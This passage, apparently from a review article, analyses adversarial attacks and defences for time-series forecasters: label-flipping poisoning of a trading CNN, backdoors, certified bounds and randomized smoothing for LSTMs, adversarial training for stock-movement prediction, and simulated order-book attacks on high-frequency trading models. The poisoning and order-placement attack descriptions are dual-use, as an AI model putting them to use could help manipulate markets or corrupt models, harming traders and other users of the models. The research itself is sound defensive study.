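Adversarial training raised the LSTM's error by 0.34 points without an attack and lowered it by 0.31 points under PGD, so it would reduce the average error only if more than half of all forecasts were attacked. It raised the CNN's error by 0.98 points without an attack and lowered it by 38.41 under PGD, so it would reduce the average error if more than about one forecast in 40 were attacked.

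The LSTM had little excess sensitivity for adversarial training to remove. Heinrich and colleagues estimate from a turbine's power curve that a change in wind speed of 0.5 metres per second should never alter output by more than 10% of capacity. If PGD always pushed the forecast away from the truth, it moved the LSTM's forecast by roughly 8 points at most, which is within that limit. It moved the ordinary CNN's forecast by about 41 points or more, far above it.

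Targeted attacks gave a similar result. Heinrich and colleagues tried to make the models produce rising, falling, constant and zigzag forecasts. They scored robustness from 0 to 1, based on how much accuracy fell and how close the forecast came to the attacker's target. Adversarial training raised the CNN's scores from almost 0 to between 0.69 and 0.79. The LSTM's scores were already between 0.86 and 0.90, and rose to between 0.90 and 0.93. In one example, the attack had to change wind speeds by about 10 metres per second to bring the ordinary LSTM's forecast close to the target, and the altered wind speeds often had the same shape as the false forecast.

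These results don't show that LSTMs are inherently more robust than CNNs, because the two models had different tasks, data and clean errors. Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the number of inputs explains the gap. For each hour it predicts, the CNN takes five maps of 100 by 85 points, or 42,500 wind speeds. The LSTM's attacker could change only eight, and could not change the past output that the model also takes as input. By the √n ratio for linear forecasters, a chosen perturbation would have about 206 times the effect of a random one with 42,500 inputs, but only 2.8 times with eight.

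The defended models faced the same kind of attack and the same budget in training and testing, so their response to larger changes is unknown.

### Poisoned training data

All these defences assume that the original training data are sound. Data poisoning violates this assumption by altering the training data so that the resulting model makes errors, even on untouched inputs. Most of the attacks described so far are evasion attacks, which leave the model unchanged and alter its inputs when it makes a forecast. Krishan and colleagues call their perturbed test inputs "poisoned", but theirs was an evasion attack because it targeted a model that had already been trained.

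Adversarial training offers no obvious protection against wrong labels, the answers a model learns from. It teaches a model to give the recorded answer for every small change in the input, so if that answer is wrong, the model learns to give it more reliably.

Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models*, tested this kind of poisoning on a CNN. The CNN read 30 days of changes in Google's share price and chose "buy" or "sell" based on where the price would be 14 days later. They first trained a clean model and calculated how much each of its trades on the training data would have earned. They then swapped the buy and sell labels on the 10% of windows with the worst results, so that some of the costliest trades were labelled as correct, and trained a new model on the altered data.

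In a trading simulation on later data, the clean model made $2,748 and the poisoned model lost $915. The loss rose from 2.65 to 5.8, but accuracy fell only slightly. Gallagher and colleagues suggest this is because accuracy counts every mistake equally, while profit depends on the size of the price move. Checking accuracy alone could miss the attack.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Another clean model in the same paper had a loss of 4.95, compared with 2.65 for the first, which Gallagher and colleagues attribute to retraining from new random weights. This 2.3 difference is not much smaller than the 3.15 they attribute to poisoning. Both clean models also did worse on this measure than a model that always gave "buy" and "sell" a 50% chance each, which would have a loss of about 0.69. Gallagher and colleagues report no runs with randomly chosen label swaps and test no defence.

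Swapped labels should also be easy to find here. The labels come from the prices, so anyone with a clean copy of the price history can recompute them and compare. Altered prices would be harder to spot, but each one would appear as an input in some windows and affect the label in another.

Ghahremani, Podshyvalin and Taheri (2026), in *Evaluating and defending against adversarial attacks on LLM-generated LSTM Models*, tested attacks on LSTMs that large language models had coded. *The Performance of the LSTM-based Code Generated by Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) had found that such LSTMs forecast about as well as ones that people had built and tuned by hand. Ghahremani and colleagues tried three attacks, covering both poisoned training data and perturbed inputs (evasion), with a defence for each. The defences reduced the loss of accuracy, but the models remained vulnerable.

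An LSTM cell follows the same equations whether a person or a language model writes the code. The language model can affect robustness only through choices such as the number of layers, the scaling of the data and the length of training. Showing that it caused a weakness would require running the same attacks on hand-written LSTMs trained on the same data.

Some recent poisoning attacks plant a backdoor, which is harder to notice because the model forecasts normally until a particular pattern appears in its input. *TimeGuard* (2026) defends against backdoors during training and was tested on eight forecasting architectures with traffic data. Against BadTime, a 2025 attack, it offered the best balance of protection and clean accuracy among the defences tested, and its average error on clean data was lower than that of ordinary training.

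## Proved limits on how far a forecast can move

PGD can fail to spoil a defended LSTM's forecast even when a damaging perturbation exists. A certified bound is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can move the forecast by more than a stated amount. Suppose a model forecasts $101 for a share that last traded at $100. An attack has moved the forecast by $0.40, and a certified bound limits the movement to $1.50. The worst case lies between those two figures, and stronger attacks or better proofs could narrow the range. If a proof lowered the bound to less than $1, no attack within the budget could turn the predicted rise into a fall.

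A certified bound measures stability, not accuracy. A model that always forecasts $100 has a certified bound of zero.

### Passing a range through one LSTM step

The simplest proof replaces each number in the network with a range that must contain it. An input x becomes the range from x − ε to x + ε, and each later calculation turns ranges into new ranges. The sigmoid and tanh functions always rise, so the ends of the input range give the ends of the output range. Multiplying two ranges gives a new range, which runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their ends.

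If the forget gate lies in [0.8, 0.9] and the old memory in [−1, 2], the four products of their endpoints are −0.8, −0.9, 1.6 and 1.8, so the retained memory lies in [−0.9, 1.8]. The table completes the step with invented ranges for the other gates.

| Quantity | Calculation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Retained memory | [0.8, 0.9] × [−1, 2] | [−0.9, 1.8] |
| New content | [0.4, 0.6] × [−0.5, 0.1] | [−0.3, 0.06] |
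| New memory | sum of the two | [−1.2, 1.86] |
| Hidden state | [0.5, 0.7] × tanh of new memory | [−0.58, 0.67] |

These ranges are safe but often much too wide, because they are calculated as if quantities varied independently, when many depend on the same inputs. Suppose one part of a network computes x, another computes 0.9x, and the forecast is the difference, 0.1x. If x lies in [−1, 1], the forecast lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. Subtracting the range of 0.9x from the range of x gives [−1.9, 1.9], which is 19 times as wide as the true range.

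An uncertain gate can also widen the range of the memory. Multiplying a memory in [4, 5] by a forget gate in [0.8, 0.9] gives [3.2, 4.5], so the width grows from 1 to 1.3, even though any fixed gate value in that range would shrink it. The hidden state then feeds into all the gates at the next step and widens their ranges too. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) describes how such errors spread through the recurrent connections and accumulate over time.

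Proved bounds can loosen only as far as the fixed band that contains every forecast of an LSTM with a linear output layer. This band is the same for every input, so a proof that gives nothing tighter provides no information about the particular input being tested.

### Bounding the gates with planes

Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, published what they believed to be the first method with guarantees for LSTMs. It replaces each product of a gate and another quantity with two planes, one that is never below the product and one that is never above it. For a forget gate f in [0.8, 0.9] and a memory c in [−1, 2], one valid pair is

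0.8c − f + 0.8 ≤ f · c ≤ 0.9c − f + 0.9

The planes are at most 0.3 apart, while the range [−0.9, 1.8] is 2.7 wide. The planes also keep c and f as variables, so related terms can cancel later, as x and 0.9x should have done above.

POPQORN's planes use the input to the sigmoid instead of the gate value f, which makes the surface curved. The program finds the planes by gradient descent and then works backwards from the output. Where a product has a positive weight in the output, the upper plane replaces it, and where the weight is negative, the lower plane does. Repeating this back to the first step leaves a linear function of the inputs:

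output ≤ v₁x₁ + … + vₙxₙ + k

Under an L∞ budget of ε, an attacker can raise the right-hand side by at most ε · (|v₁| + … + |vₙ|), the same formula as for a linear forecaster. Reversing the choice of planes gives the lower limit.

Ko and colleagues tested only classifiers because it is less clear what counts as a mistake in other tasks. For a forecaster, the upper and lower limits on the output are themselves the result, so there is no need to define a mistake.

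The experiment used images of handwritten digits, each cut into 4, 7 or 14 slices, and fed one slice to the LSTM at each step. In the table, the certified size is the average perturbation that POPQORN proved harmless, measured as the largest change to any pixel. The attack size is the average perturbation with which an attack changed the predicted digit.

| Steps | LSTM units | Certified size | Attack size | Ratio |
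|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 0.0202 | 0.255 | 13 |
| 4 | 128 | 0.0218 | 0.330 | 15 |
| 7 | 32 | 0.0165 | 0.264 | 16 |
| 14 | 32 | 0.0099 | 0.315 | 32 |

The smallest harmful perturbation lies between the certified size and the size the attack needed. Going from 4 steps to 14 halved the certified size, but the attack needed a larger perturbation, so the longer network was probably no more fragile and the proof had become looser. On a server with 16 graphics processors, the calculation for 1,000 images took about four hours with 4 steps and a day with 14.

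### Tighter planes and longer sequences

*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a verifier called Prover that finds tighter planes more quickly. Prover samples 100 points on the curved surface and uses linear programming to fit a plane as close to them as possible while keeping them all on one side. The plane may still cross the surface between the sampled points, so Prover calculates exactly how far it crosses at the worst point and shifts the plane by that amount.

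The closest plane for each product doesn't always give the tightest limit on the final output. So Prover computes five candidate planes for each side of each product and uses gradient descent to find the mixture that best proves the result for a given input. On a 7-step LSTM, Prover took 348 seconds per image with this refinement and 65 seconds without it, while POPQORN took 2,160. Both versions of Prover also proved robustness to larger perturbations than POPQORN did.

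The number of steps affected certification more than the number of units. With changes of up to 0.01 in every pixel, Prover certified 91% of images for a 4-step LSTM with 32 units and 95% for one with 128 units. With 7 steps and 32 units, it certified only 63%. Most of the other 37% were probably stable at 0.01 too, even though Prover couldn't certify them, since the attack on POPQORN's 7-step LSTM needed an average change of 0.264.

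Prover also handled a motion-sensor classifier with four LSTM layers of 256 units each, and recordings of spoken digits that averaged 14.7 steps. On a harder set of 35 spoken words, it certified 46% of recordings against a perturbation 100 decibels quieter than the signal, or one hundred-thousandth of the peak amplitude. The sequences in both studies are much shorter than the 60-day windows common in price forecasting.

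Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, report higher accuracy than earlier verifiers on images, speech and film-review-style sentiment tasks. They attribute this to choosing the upper and lower planes together, but choosing them separately would give the same result, because the objective is a sum of one term for each plane and each plane has its own constraints. The new part of the objective is a penalty on tilt, which favours flatter planes.

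Lin and Hong's method, from June 2026, splits a wide range into parts and bounds each part separately. Splitting each of ten ranges in two produces up to 1,024 cases, so the method ranks the time steps by their influence on the result and splits ranges only at the top-ranked steps. It improved on unsplit bounds in tests on images and pen strokes.

Other recent work changes the network to make the proof easier. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (November 2026) applies interval bounds to selective state-space models, a newer family of recurrent networks. The LSTM certification work it lists is all for classifiers and mostly concerns word substitutions in text. It includes a 2026 method that trains the network with a penalty to make it easier to certify. For models that output numbers, much of the recent work uses random noise instead.

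### Averaging over random noise

Randomised smoothing replaces a model's forecast with its average forecast over many noisy copies of the input:

g(x) = average of f(x + e), where each entry of e is normal noise with standard deviation σ

Randomized smoothing needs no access to the LSTM's gates, and *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) notes that it needs no retraining. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) centres its certificate on the smoothed model's prediction, so a user can compute the certificate before the true value is known.

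The guarantee is easiest to state for a probability. Let p be the share of noisy copies for which the model forecasts a price above some fixed level, such as $100. The normal quantile Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. If an attacker changes the input by a Euclidean distance d, the new share p′ satisfies

| Φ⁻¹(p′) − Φ⁻¹(p) | ≤ d/σ

If half of the noisy copies of the input give a forecast above $100, then p = 0.5 and its standard normal quantile is 0. A perturbation of size d = σ/2, half the standard deviation of the noise, can move the quantile by at most 0.5 in either direction, so p stays between 0.31 and 0.69. If p starts at 0.8, the same perturbation leaves it above 0.63, so most of the noisy copies still give a forecast above $100.

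The bound holds because the attack only shifts the distribution of noisy inputs by d. When d is small compared with σ, the original and shifted distributions overlap so much that no model, however erratic, can respond very differently to them on average. The bound doesn't depend on the number of LSTM steps, so it doesn't loosen from one step to the next.

The length of the window still matters because d is an L2 size. If an attacker changes all 60 prices in a window equally, keeping d within σ/2 limits each change to 0.065σ. With noise of $1 per price, this guarantee covers a change of only about 6 cents to each price.

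A bound on the average forecast also requires limits on the model's output. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026), which certifies anomaly detectors, gives the rule for a model whose output always lies between l and u. It rescales the average to a value between 0 and 1, then applies the quantile rule. Suppose an LSTM can only forecast prices between $80 and $120 and its smoothed forecast is $100. The proof then guarantees only that a perturbation of σ/2 will keep the forecast between $92.34 and $107.66, a range far too wide to settle whether the price will rise tomorrow.

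Using the median of the noisy forecasts can give a much tighter bound. By the same rule, after a perturbation of σ/2, the median stays between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the original noisy forecasts. If those forecasts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $0.50, the median can move by at most $0.25.

In practice, a program estimates p from a limited number of noisy copies. With 100 copies and p near 0.5, the standard error is 5 percentage points. A valid certificate must allow for this error, and the formula for classifiers in *Position* (2025) uses confidence limits instead of the raw estimates. The guarantee then holds only at the chosen confidence level.

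### Smoothing a probabilistic LSTM

Yoon and colleagues applied smoothing to DeepAR, the LSTM forecaster that Dang-Nhu and colleagues had attacked. Their version draws new noise for every sampled path, so the result is a smoothed distribution rather than a single average. They measure how far an attack moves this distribution by the average shift in its quantiles, called the Wasserstein distance. For a very small perturbation of size d, their theorem gives

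average quantile shift ≤ (d/σ) · ∫ φ( Φ⁻¹( G(r) ) ) dr

Here G(r) is the smoothed probability of a value no higher than r, and φ is the standard normal density. If the smoothed forecast is normal with standard deviation s, the integral equals s and the limit becomes s · d/σ, so the guarantee is looser for wider forecasts. For example, if a ten-day return forecast has a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, a perturbation of size σ/2 could move it by up to 3.5 points, which is enough to reverse many trading signals.

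The tests used the attack of Dang-Nhu and colleagues with its relative budget. The table shows the next-step forecast error, calculated as the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of the true values. The third and fourth models were also trained on data with 10% random noise. The smoothing noise was 50% of each value for exchange rates and traffic, and 10% for electricity.

| Data | Budget | Ordinary | Smoothed | Trained on noise | Both |
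|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 0 | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| Exchange rates | 0.4 | 0.108 | 0.090 | 0.045 | 0.043 |
| Traffic | 0 | 0.146 | 0.196 | 0.149 | 0.186 |
| Traffic | 0.4 | 0.342 | 0.321 | 0.265 | 0.278 |
| Electricity | 0 | 0.071 | 0.066 | 0.069 | 0.065 |
| Electricity | 0.4 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.165 | 0.161 |

Smoothing alone nearly doubled the error on clean exchange rates and cut the error under attack by only 17%. Training on noise cut the error under attack by 58%, but it gives no proved limit on how far the forecast can move. On clean exchange rates, training on noise made the next-day forecast worse but lowered the average error over the full 30 days from 0.024 to 0.018.

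A budget of 0.4 lets an attacker change the latest exchange rate by 40%, which would move a forecast that just repeats the latest rate by 40% too. Under this attack, even the ordinary LSTM had an error of only 10.8%, so it was much steadier than that forecast.

The guarantee accounts for little of the measured protection. For exchange rates, d/σ = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so under the guarantee a probability of 0.5 could still move as far as 0.21 or 0.79. For electricity, d/σ is 4, so the same probability could move almost all the way to 0 or 1.

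Yoon and colleagues also tested a single false observation at the end of the series, which is closer to an attack on a live feed. Doubling the newest exchange rate moved the ordinary model's later forecasts by 15% on average. Adding noise to the values after the original window reduced this to 10%, and training on noise reduced it to 3.6%. But when the new value was correct, smoothing raised the disagreement between old and new forecasts from 0.3% to 2.4%.

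### Attacking one series through others

In *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Liu, Park and colleagues extended smoothing to DeepVAR, a version of DeepAR that forecasts several series together. Their attacker tries to halve or double the forecast for one series by altering a few of the nine others.

The first version of the attack runs PGD on all nine series, adds up the size of the changes in each, and keeps only the changes to the series with the largest totals. The second learns a probability distribution over perturbations, including which series to alter, and draws the attack from it.

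The forecast error here is the quantile loss, which scores the whole forecast distribution. On electricity data, altering one other series with the first version raised the error by 20%, and altering five raised it by 102%. Altering five with the second version more than tripled the error. On traffic data, altering one or three series with the first version slightly reduced the error.

The paper presents the attack as a threat to stock forecasts but does not test it on share prices, and the changes it allows are enormous by market standards. Each altered value can change by up to half of the largest past value, which is $50 if the highest price was $100. Perturbations of one series computed on a separate single-series model did a third as much damage as those computed on DeepVAR, so part of the effect did not depend on knowing how DeepVAR relates the series.

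The proved limit for smoothing is of little use at this scale. For a perturbation of Euclidean size ‖δ‖ and a forecaster of m series, Liu and colleagues prove that no smoothed cumulative probability changes by more than

√m · ‖δ‖ / σ

With ten series and a perturbation of σ/2, the limit on the change in probability is 1.58, which is uninformative because probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The quantile rule limits the change to about 0.20. Neither limit helps against the tested attacks. Changing all 96 values of one series by half their size gives a relative distance of 4.9, which is 49 times the noise scale of 0.1.

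Their other defence, a form of adversarial training, trains the forecaster and the attack-generating distribution in turn so that each adapts to the other, but it gives no certificate. The table compares the quantile loss under the first version of the attack. The smoothed model was also trained on noisy data.

| Data | Series altered | No defence | Trained on noise | Smoothed | Trained against attacker |
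|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0 | 0.228 | 0.157 | 0.153 | 0.184 |
| Traffic | 9 | 0.464 | 0.406 | 0.424 | 0.197 |
| Electricity | 0 | 0.285 | 0.229 | 0.218 | 0.215 |
| Electricity | 9 | 0.828 | 0.841 | 0.833 | 0.750 |
| Wikipedia views | 0 | 0.165 | 0.087 | 0.080 | 0.233 |
| Wikipedia views | 9 | 0.628 | 0.436 | 0.445 | 0.219 |

Training against the attacker worked best when all nine series were altered, but on Wikipedia page views it raised the error on unaltered data by 42%. That model also had a lower error with three series altered, 0.147, than with none. An attack shouldn't improve a forecast, so the test was probably too noisy to measure the loss of accuracy precisely.

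Smoothing added little benefit beyond training on noise, as Yoon and colleagues also found in their tests. More noise gave some protection but increased the error on clean data. On the electricity data, raising the smoothing and training noise from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the clean error by 40%, from 0.218 to 0.305. With nine series altered, the error fell by 12%, from 0.833 to 0.734.

The benefit of training against the attacker also depends on the measure of error. When the attacker altered nine electricity series, this defence reduced the quantile loss by 9% but raised the average percentage error of the central forecast from 101% to 125%, so a user relying only on the central forecast would have been better off with the undefended model.

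## Adversarial training to predict stock movements

Adversarial training usually makes a forecaster slightly less accurate on clean data, as it did for wind power. But Feng, Chen and colleagues (2018) reported in *Enhancing Stock Movement Prediction with Adversarial Training* that their LSTM predicted rises and falls in share prices more accurately on clean data after training on perturbed examples. They used the technique as a regulariser, to keep the model from fitting the noise in its training data. They also claimed that it made the model more robust, which needs separate evidence.

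### From past prices to a score

The model, Adv-ALSTM, takes 2 to 15 days of data and predicts whether a share will close higher or lower the next day. Its inputs are eleven ratios for each day, such as the return since the previous close and the 30-day average price relative to the latest close. The LSTM turns them into one hidden state hₜ per day.

A basic LSTM forecaster uses only the last hidden state. Adv-ALSTM adds attention, which takes a weighted average of all of them:

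a = Σ αₜ hₜ, where αₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σ exp(sₖ) and sₜ = u · tanh(W hₜ + b)

The exponentials turn each day's score sₜ into a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. The model joins a and the last hidden state into one list of features, e. A linear layer then computes ŷ = w·e + c, and the model predicts a rise when ŷ is positive.

Training uses the hinge loss, with y = +1 for a rise and y = −1 for a fall:

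loss = max( 0, 1 − yŷ )

An output of 0.3 gives a loss of 0.7 if the share rose and 1.3 if it fell. The loss is zero only when the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1.

### Perturbing the features instead of the prices

Prices move throughout the day, so Feng and colleagues treat each recorded price as one random sample of a noisy process. They argue that a good model should give the same prediction for slightly different samples. When they trained the same network normally, its loss fell on the training data but fluctuated without falling on later data, and a stronger penalty on large weights did not help.

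They chose not to perturb the inputs, because computing gradients back through every LSTM step is slow and changes on different days might interact. They perturb the features e instead, in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

r = ε · g / ‖g‖, where g = ∂loss / ∂e

The training objective is the sum of the ordinary loss, the weight penalty, and the loss at e + r multiplied by a weight β. This is a variant of the min-max objective in which the attacker perturbs the features and the objective still includes the loss on clean examples.

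Suppose e = (0.4, 0.1), w = (0.3, 0.4), c = 0 and the share price rose. The output is 0.16 and the loss is 0.84. The gradient is (−0.3, −0.4), so with ε = 0.1 the perturbation is (−0.06, −0.08). Adding it to e lowers the output to 0.11 and raises the loss to 0.89.

The last layer is linear, so the gradient is always −y·w as long as the loss is above zero. Every share that rose therefore gets the same perturbation, and every share that fell gets its mirror image. The perturbed loss is

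max( 0, 1 − yŷ + ε‖w‖ )

In effect, the method penalises large weights in the last layer. It simulates random prices poorly, because at any point in training it applies perturbations of the same size to stable and volatile shares.

The extra loss term also weakens the original weight penalty relative to the data term. In the plots of Feng and colleagues, the outputs lie roughly between −0.6 and 0.6. If the same is true in training, the hinge loss is never zero, and the two loss terms add up to (1 + β)(1 − yŷ) + βε‖w‖. With β = 1, the data term doubles, while the original penalty keeps the strength chosen for normal training. Some of the gain may come from this change in balance, which doesn't require adversarial examples.

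### The reported gain in accuracy

The first dataset, ACL18, covers 88 heavily traded American stocks. Training used data from January 2014 to July 2015, validation (choosing the model's settings) used the next two months, and testing used the last three months of 2015. The second dataset, KDD17, covers 50 American stocks, with training data from 2007 to 2014, validation data from 2015 and test data from 2016.

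Feng and colleagues count a next-day gain of at least 0.55% as a rise and a loss of at least 0.5% as a fall. They drop every case in between, so their scores cover only days with a clear move, and a trader could not identify those days in advance. According to *Spatiotemporal Transformer for Stock Movement Prediction* (2023), these thresholds leave both datasets with almost equal numbers of rises and falls.

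The table gives directional accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for random guessing and −1 for predictions that are always wrong. ALSTM is the same network trained normally, and Rand-ALSTM is the network trained on random perturbations.

| Model | ACL18 accuracy | ACL18 MCC | KDD17 accuracy | KDD17 MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.18% | 0.067 | 51.62% | 0.018 |
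| ALSTM | 54.90% | 0.104 | 51.94% | 0.026 |
| Rand-ALSTM | 55.08% | 0.110 | 52.43% | 0.041 |
| Adv-ALSTM | 57.20% | 0.148 | 53.05% | 0.052 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 percentage points on ACL18 and 1.1 on KDD17 over five runs. The spread was 0.7 points for ALSTM on both datasets and 2 points for Rand-ALSTM on ACL18, but the paper doesn't report the spread for Adv-ALSTM.

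The random control is also imperfect. Rand-ALSTM perturbs the inputs while Adv-ALSTM perturbs the features, so the two differ in where the perturbation is applied as well as in its direction. Adv-ALSTM also had a tuning advantage, because its search covered up to 35 combinations of β and ε on top of ALSTM's best settings.

The ACL18 test also covers only 64 trading days, and shares tend to rise and fall together, so a few days could decide the ranking. One of the paper's simple rules shows how little the networks had learned. It predicts that a price will move back towards its 30-day average, and it was right only 46.21% of the time on ACL18 and 48.46% on KDD17. The opposite rule would have scored 53.79% and 51.54%, about as well as the plain LSTM, although choosing it would have required hindsight.

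### Reruns and later comparisons

Later runs mostly produced a smaller gain or a lower score. *Conditional Mutual information-based Contrastive Loss for Financial Time Series Forecasting* (2020) used the same ACL18 features and reports 54.35% for ALSTM and 55.25% for the adversarial version, with spreads of 1.0 and 1.3 points. The 0.9-point difference is smaller than either spread.

In ten further runs of the public code with its default settings, Adv-ALSTM averaged 53.8% accuracy on ACL18, more than three points below the original figure. Adversarial training still helped, since ALSTM averaged 49.2%, which is below chance. On KDD17, both models averaged 51.7%.

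Many papers still copy the original 57.20% as their baseline. Albada and Sonola (2025) did so in *Predicting Stock Movement with BERTweet and Transformers* and reported that their own models, which also take tweets as input, fell short of it. Their best accuracy, 56.9%, would have beaten Adv-ALSTM in either set of later runs.

In *Selective transfer learning with adversarial training for stock movement prediction*, Li, Dai and Zheng combined adversarial training with a method that selects useful training data from other sources. *Spatiotemporal Transformer for Stock Movement Prediction* gives their 2022 results as 64.56% on ACL18 and 58.27% on KDD17. Those scores come from using both methods together, so they do not measure the effect of adversarial training alone.

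### Does it resist an attacker?

Feng and colleagues tested robustness on ACL18 by perturbing the features of the trained ALSTM and Adv-ALSTM models. ALSTM's relative loss of accuracy was 4.31 times as large as Adv-ALSTM's, and its relative loss of MCC was 6.34 times as large. Gradient masking cannot explain this result, because the perturbed features feed a linear layer, and one gradient step is the strongest possible attack on a linear layer. But a real attacker can change only prices, and the paper does not test altered prices.

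Robustness to changed features does not imply robustness to changed prices. In the worked example, suppose training doubles the features to (0.8, 0.2) and halves the weights to (0.15, 0.2). The output is still 0.16, and if the features double for every price history, the model's predictions don't change. A feature perturbation of 0.1 now moves the output by 0.025 instead of 0.05, so the model looks twice as robust, but an attacker who alters prices does as much damage as before.

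Adversarial training on features rewards this kind of rescaling. Adv-ALSTM's outputs spanned a range more than twice as wide as ALSTM's, which Feng and colleagues interpret as a safer distance from the boundary between "rise" and "fall". That distance exists in feature space, but its size in dollars depends on how strongly the LSTM's features react to prices.

A limit on price changes requires a bound on that reaction. If an input change of L2 size d never moves the features by more than K·d, then a model that withstands feature changes up to ε also withstands input changes up to ε/K. With ε = 0.1 and a made-up value of 20 for K, the safe input change is 0.005. Raising the newest closing price by 1% shifts all eleven of that day's ratios by about 0.8 to 1 percentage point, which is a total L2 change of about 0.032. The model would therefore be guaranteed to withstand a change of only 0.16%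 in that price. Feng and colleagues do not estimate K, and nothing in their adversarial loss keeps it small.

*A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (2022) attacked models on the 88-share dataset, including one based on an LSTM. It altered the tweets used as input but not the prices, and it did not attack Adv-ALSTM.

### Adv-SHNets

In *Adv-SHNets*, Zu, Wu and colleagues (2026) build on this approach, keeping the perturbed features but changing the network. They argue that one day of prices contains too little information to be a useful step for an LSTM, so their model splits the window into overlapping segments and runs a lower LSTM over each. Attention then weights the segments, and an upper LSTM combines them into 16 features. The model also learns a representation of each share and each weekday.

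Unlike the perturbation used by Feng and colleagues, the one printed here does not depend on the true label. It is the feature change that makes the output as large as possible in absolute size, up to a cap of 0.6. If the output is +0.1, following the gradient raises it, towards a more confident "rise". If the share did rise, the perturbed example is easier than the original. An attack that reverses predictions would have to push outputs towards zero, so either the formula contains a sign error or the training examples are not adversarial in the usual sense.

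Zu and colleagues report these results:

| Model | ACL18 accuracy | ACL18 MCC | KDD17 accuracy | KDD17 MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 65.50% | 0.002 | 60.50% | 0.176 |
| ALSTM | 65.54% | 0.014 | 60.57% | 0.178 |
| Adv-ALSTM | 53.04% | 0.063 | 50.94% | 0.020 |
| LSTM with a graph of related shares | 63.84% | 0.064 | 61.70% | 0.185 |
| Adv-SHNets | 65.87% | 0.190 | 61.14% | 0.193 |

On ACL18, Adv-SHNets is 12.8 points more accurate than Adv-ALSTM but only 0.4 points more accurate than the plain LSTM. The plain LSTM's MCC is almost zero and its F1 score is 0.02, which suggests that it hardly ever predicts a rise. Such a model could reach the plain LSTM's 65.5% accuracy only if about two-thirds of the test cases were falls. The usual thresholds produce nearly equal classes, so the labels here were probably different, perhaps because small moves that other studies drop were counted as falls.

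At least one of the rival scores probably came from a test with the usual labels. Zu and colleagues list a transfer-learning model at 58.00% with an MCC of 0.168, almost exactly the published figures given for it in *Spatiotemporal Transformer for Stock Movement Prediction*. An accuracy of 65.87% on a test where two-thirds of the movements are falls is not comparable with 58% on a balanced test. The MCC of 0.190 is better evidence that Adv-SHNets learned something, since always predicting a fall would score zero on that measure.

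Other figures in the paper are inconsistent. The accuracy of Adv-SHNets on ACL18 peaked at 58% in a test of different segment lengths and overlaps, far below the 65.87% in the main results. The printed validation period for KDD17 includes the whole test year, which would let the researchers choose the model using the test data. This may be a misprint, because the printed training period starts and ends on the same day.

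Zu and colleagues report that removing adversarial training lowered accuracy in most cases, and they take this as evidence of robustness to noise. They don't attack the prices or the features, so the paper has no evidence on whether the model would resist an attacker.

### Training against a changed market

Research on hedging tests more directly whether adversarial training works as a regulariser, by checking whether it helps when the market changes. A hedging model sets how much stock to hold at each step to offset losses on an option, rather than predicting whether a price will rise.

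*Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) trained such models on simulated prices and evaluated them on market data. With fixed simulator parameters, adversarial training improved the result for all five companies, in one case from −2.26 to −0.58 (higher is better). Combining adversarial training with varied simulator parameters gave better results than adversarial training alone for two companies and worse results for three.

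*Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets* (2026) fitted separate simulators to prices from 2008–2019 for training, 2020–2023 for validation and 2024–2025 for testing. Real prices fell less severely in the test period than in the earlier two, so an overly cautious model could have done badly. Combining two kinds of adversarial training gave lower test risk than using either kind alone, for all five shares and both ways of simulating the training data. Its advantage over ordinary training varied from share to share.

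## Attacks placed through the order book

Feng and colleagues perturbed features inside their model, and Dang-Nhu and colleagues rewrote 241 days of past prices. Traders can do neither, but they can place orders, and some short-term forecasters take an exchange's open orders as input. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021) simulated an attacker who could only place orders. Their LSTM was the most robust model against attacks that used its own gradients, but perturbations computed on another network fooled it more often than they fooled any other model. They took this as a sign of gradient masking, in which uninformative gradients make a model look robust.

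### From open orders to a forecast

An order book lists the open offers to buy and sell a share. For each price, it gives the number of shares that traders want to buy or sell, called the size. An order to buy at $9.00 stays in the book until someone sells at that price or the buyer cancels.

Goldblum and colleagues took the ten best buy prices and the ten best sell prices on the Nasdaq exchange and reduced each snapshot of the book to one number, the size-weighted average (SWA):

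SWA = Σ pᵢsᵢ / Σ sᵢ

Here pᵢ is a price, sᵢ is its size, and the sums cover all 20 prices. Suppose a smaller book holds buy orders for 600 shares at $9.00 and 400 at $8.99, and sell orders for 500 at $9.01 and 500 at $9.02. Its SWA is $9.0055. A new order to buy 200 shares at $8.99 lowers it to $9.0041, although no shares have changed hands.

The SWA is an odd substitute for the price because extra demand from buyers lowers it. Traders usually take extra demand as a sign that the price will rise. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, describe a common predictor of the next price move, (V_b − V_a) / (V_b + V_a), where V_b and V_a are the sizes at the best buy and sell prices. Extra demand at the best buy price raises this predictor.

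A 60-second input window holds 6,000 values, one from each snapshot taken every hundredth of a second. The models predicted whether, in the next ten seconds, the SWA would rise past one threshold, fall past another, or stay between them. The researchers set the thresholds so that a third of the training cases fell in the middle class. A random guess among the three classes is right 33.3% of the time.

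### What the simulated attacker can change

The attacker can add shares at any of the 20 listed prices but cannot change the prices, so the SWA always stays between the lowest and highest of them.

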